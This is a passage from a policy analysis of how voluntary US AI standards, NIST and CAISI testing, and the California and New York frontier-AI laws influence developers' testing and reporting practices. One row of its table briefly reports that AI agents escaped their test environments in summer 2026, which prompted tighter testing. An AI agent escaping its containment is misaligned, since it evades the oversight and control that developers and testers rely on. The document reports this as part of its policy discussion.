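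A published guideline is evidence, but judges don't have to treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held the tug's owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the boat had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried one at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Likewise, an AI developer might lose a lawsuit despite following every published guideline, or win one after departing from a guideline for a good reason.

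Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". They cite no decision in which a court has treated an AI framework this way, so for now this is a prediction about AI cases. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, makes the related point that courts face more uncertainty about liability without common standards.

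A secret standard is less useful in court. Claimants could not easily show that a developer ignored the NSA's classified threshold for covered models, because they would not know what it was. NIST's published methods are better suited to such claims, even though they have less official weight.

An insurer could act before anyone is harmed, by charging more for a policy if the applicant doesn't follow a recognised standard. Cyber insurers already ask about precautions such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. To base premiums on AI testing, however, an insurer needs to know which practices reduce losses, and accidents involving frontier models are still too few and too varied to show this reliably.

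Bank supervision may produce results sooner than the courts, because an examiner does not have to wait for a customer to lose money. OCC (2026), a document from the federal office that supervises national banks, gives examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other work. It covers testing, documentation, internal audit and the risks of relying on vendors. A bank that expects questions about its AI customer service agent will probably ask the vendor for test records, and a vendor with many bank customers would save effort by using one recognised testing method.

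### Reputation and system cards

Developers also have reason to tell the public about government tests, which they usually do in a new model's system card. A sentence about outside testing takes little effort and can reassure customers, but they may learn little from it. OpenAI, for example, left the test results out of its system card for o1. The companies' accounts of their repairs in September 2025 were more useful because they described specific faults.

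The new state laws require some of this reporting. Under the New York act, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far "third-party evaluators" took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer does not have to publish the evaluators' own findings, and may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

Exaggeration also becomes riskier. New York's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could face penalties for implying that a government institute had found its model safe when the institute had tested only one ability.

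Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, value California's law as a source of evidence for later policy. If several developers report their tests in comparable terms, legislators can see which practices are common before requiring them. The benefit will be smaller if each company chooses its own measures.

### Practices that came before the guidance

The order of events rules out some claims about the influence of federal standards. The table lists company practices alongside the federal action or state law that might seem to explain them.

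| Practice | When it began | Possible cause | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks with thresholds for dangerous abilities | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | NIST's first draft on misuse risk, July 2024; SB 53, January 2026 | The leading companies acted first |
| Mentioning government tests in a system card | By December 2024, for o1 | State reporting duties, from 2026 | The practice came first, though the laws may make it more consistent |
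| Repairing the flaws in ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | CAISI's test of the product | The test led to the repair, and no written standard was necessary |
| Evaluating models on USAi | From the platform's launch | CAISI's agreement with GSA, March 2026 | The agreement can explain only later improvements |
| Tightening tests after agents escaped | Summer 2026 | Federal incident practices, October 2026 | The breaches are the likelier cause of the first changes |

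NIST's general AI framework predates the companies' frameworks and may have influenced how developers thought about risk. But it has no thresholds for dangerous abilities, which are the central feature of the companies' documents. New York's legislators acknowledged in their act that major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing such frameworks as a best practice, but complained that not every developer gave consistent and sufficient information.

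Guidance that follows existing practice can still matter. It can bring slower companies up to the leaders' level, or make it harder for a leader to drop an expensive test when a rival releases a new model. The second effect would be almost invisible, because the company would just keep running the test.

### What would count as proof

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that NIST commissioned, explains how researchers might measure such effects. It recommends starting with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to achieve its goals. Lane wrote about standards from standards bodies, but the same reasoning applies to NIST's guidelines.

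For NIST's draft on benchmark testing, the chain might look like this:

1. Inputs: experts' time, earlier research and CAISI's experience of testing models.
2. Activities: drafting, consultation and revision.
3. Output: a published guideline.
4. Outcome: developers repeat their tests and report margins of error.
5. Goal: buyers and officials make better decisions, and fewer dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

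Publishing the guideline completes only the third step. The fourth could fail because developers find the guideline too complicated or out of date, or the fifth could fail because officials ignore the better statistics that developers report. A researcher who has written out the steps can find which one failed.

The next requirement is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. If researchers counted how many new models come with a margin of error on their hacking scores, for example, they would also need to estimate how many would have come with one anyway.

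| Companies | Year before the guideline | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that adopt the guideline | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Those that do not | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

Lane suggests comparing the changes in the two groups, a method called difference in differences, because the practice was spreading anyway and the adopters started ahead. Adopters rose by 40 points and the other companies by 25, which gives an effect of 40 − 25 = 15 points. This estimate is correct only if the adopters would also have improved by 25 points without the guideline, and companies that choose to adopt a standard may already be improving faster.

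Researchers can sometimes solve this problem by comparing companies just above a legal threshold with those just below it, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise similar. There are too few frontier developers for this to work well with the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. Comparing states would not help either if, as Brookings expects, companies use the same practices across the country, because California's law would then affect what they do in every state and leave no unaffected group.

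Lane lists some signs of adoption that are easier to observe, including downloads, citations, surveys, and whether a company's published documents match the standard's advice. These signs are useful but limited, because competitors and students can also download a guideline, and a company can cite one without changing its tests. The evidence would be more convincing if a developer started following a detailed and unusual NIST recommendation soon after NIST issued it, and credited NIST in records from the time.

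Ideally, researchers would record companies' practices before a standard appears, and Lane recommends that independent outsiders do the evaluation. The SI framework is still a draft, so NIST could arrange this before publishing the final text. Results could take a long time. Investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, although Lane thinks AI's rapid development may shorten the wait. When the report came out in January 2026, nobody had yet applied the approach to standards of any kind, including AI standards.

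### Paper compliance and the cost to small firms

Critics of voluntary standards worry that companies will produce the right documents and change little else. The MORSECORP settlement shows that this can happen even where a contract makes the standard binding. The danger is greater with a framework based on procedures, because a company can name a responsible manager, hold the meetings and fill in a risk register while running poor tests.

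Paperwork can still be useful, however. Employees can cite a written promise when managers want to skip a test, and a state attorney general can base a lawsuit on it. The promise's value depends largely on whether anyone checks that the company keeps it. Illinois's audits may provide that check, and so can CAISI's own tests when a developer allows them.

Standards can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 20 per cent at one with $10 million. The state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers from their main duties. Brookings reports a concern that companies might limit their computing or arrange their business to stay below the thresholds.

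A common standard can also help small firms. A start-up that sells to ten banks may face ten different security questionnaires, and would save money if every bank accepted one set of test results. Lane makes this argument about small suppliers, but also warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out. A standard helps a small firm only if it replaces other demands instead of adding to them.

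### Who writes the rules

Companies supply most of the detailed comments on NIST's guidance, and the state laws let each developer write its own framework. These laws are meant to hold companies to their commitments, but they may encourage companies to make less specific ones. Prosecutors can much more easily penalize a developer for breaking a precise promise than for breaking a promise to test "as appropriate."

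The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to address this. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, including minimum safety measures. The paper contrasts California's law with the RAISE Act as New York first passed it, which required developers to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York has since replaced that version with one much closer to California's.

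*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a more detailed system. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Independent examiners would then check that companies had the safeguards.

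A fixed minimum would remove the reward for vague promises, because a company could not reduce its duties by writing less. But biosafety levels are based on long experience of how particular organisms spread and which precautions contain them. AI testers often can't tell how capable a model is, and its abilities can change when it is given new tools. Officials would have to revise AI levels often, and they would need the companies' help.

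Giving NIST a part in binding rules might make developers less willing to help with its testing. They now give CAISI access to unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and they probably do so more readily because CAISI cannot fine them over the results. Congress could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to a different agency, but companies would still want to know whether that agency could get CAISI's test results.
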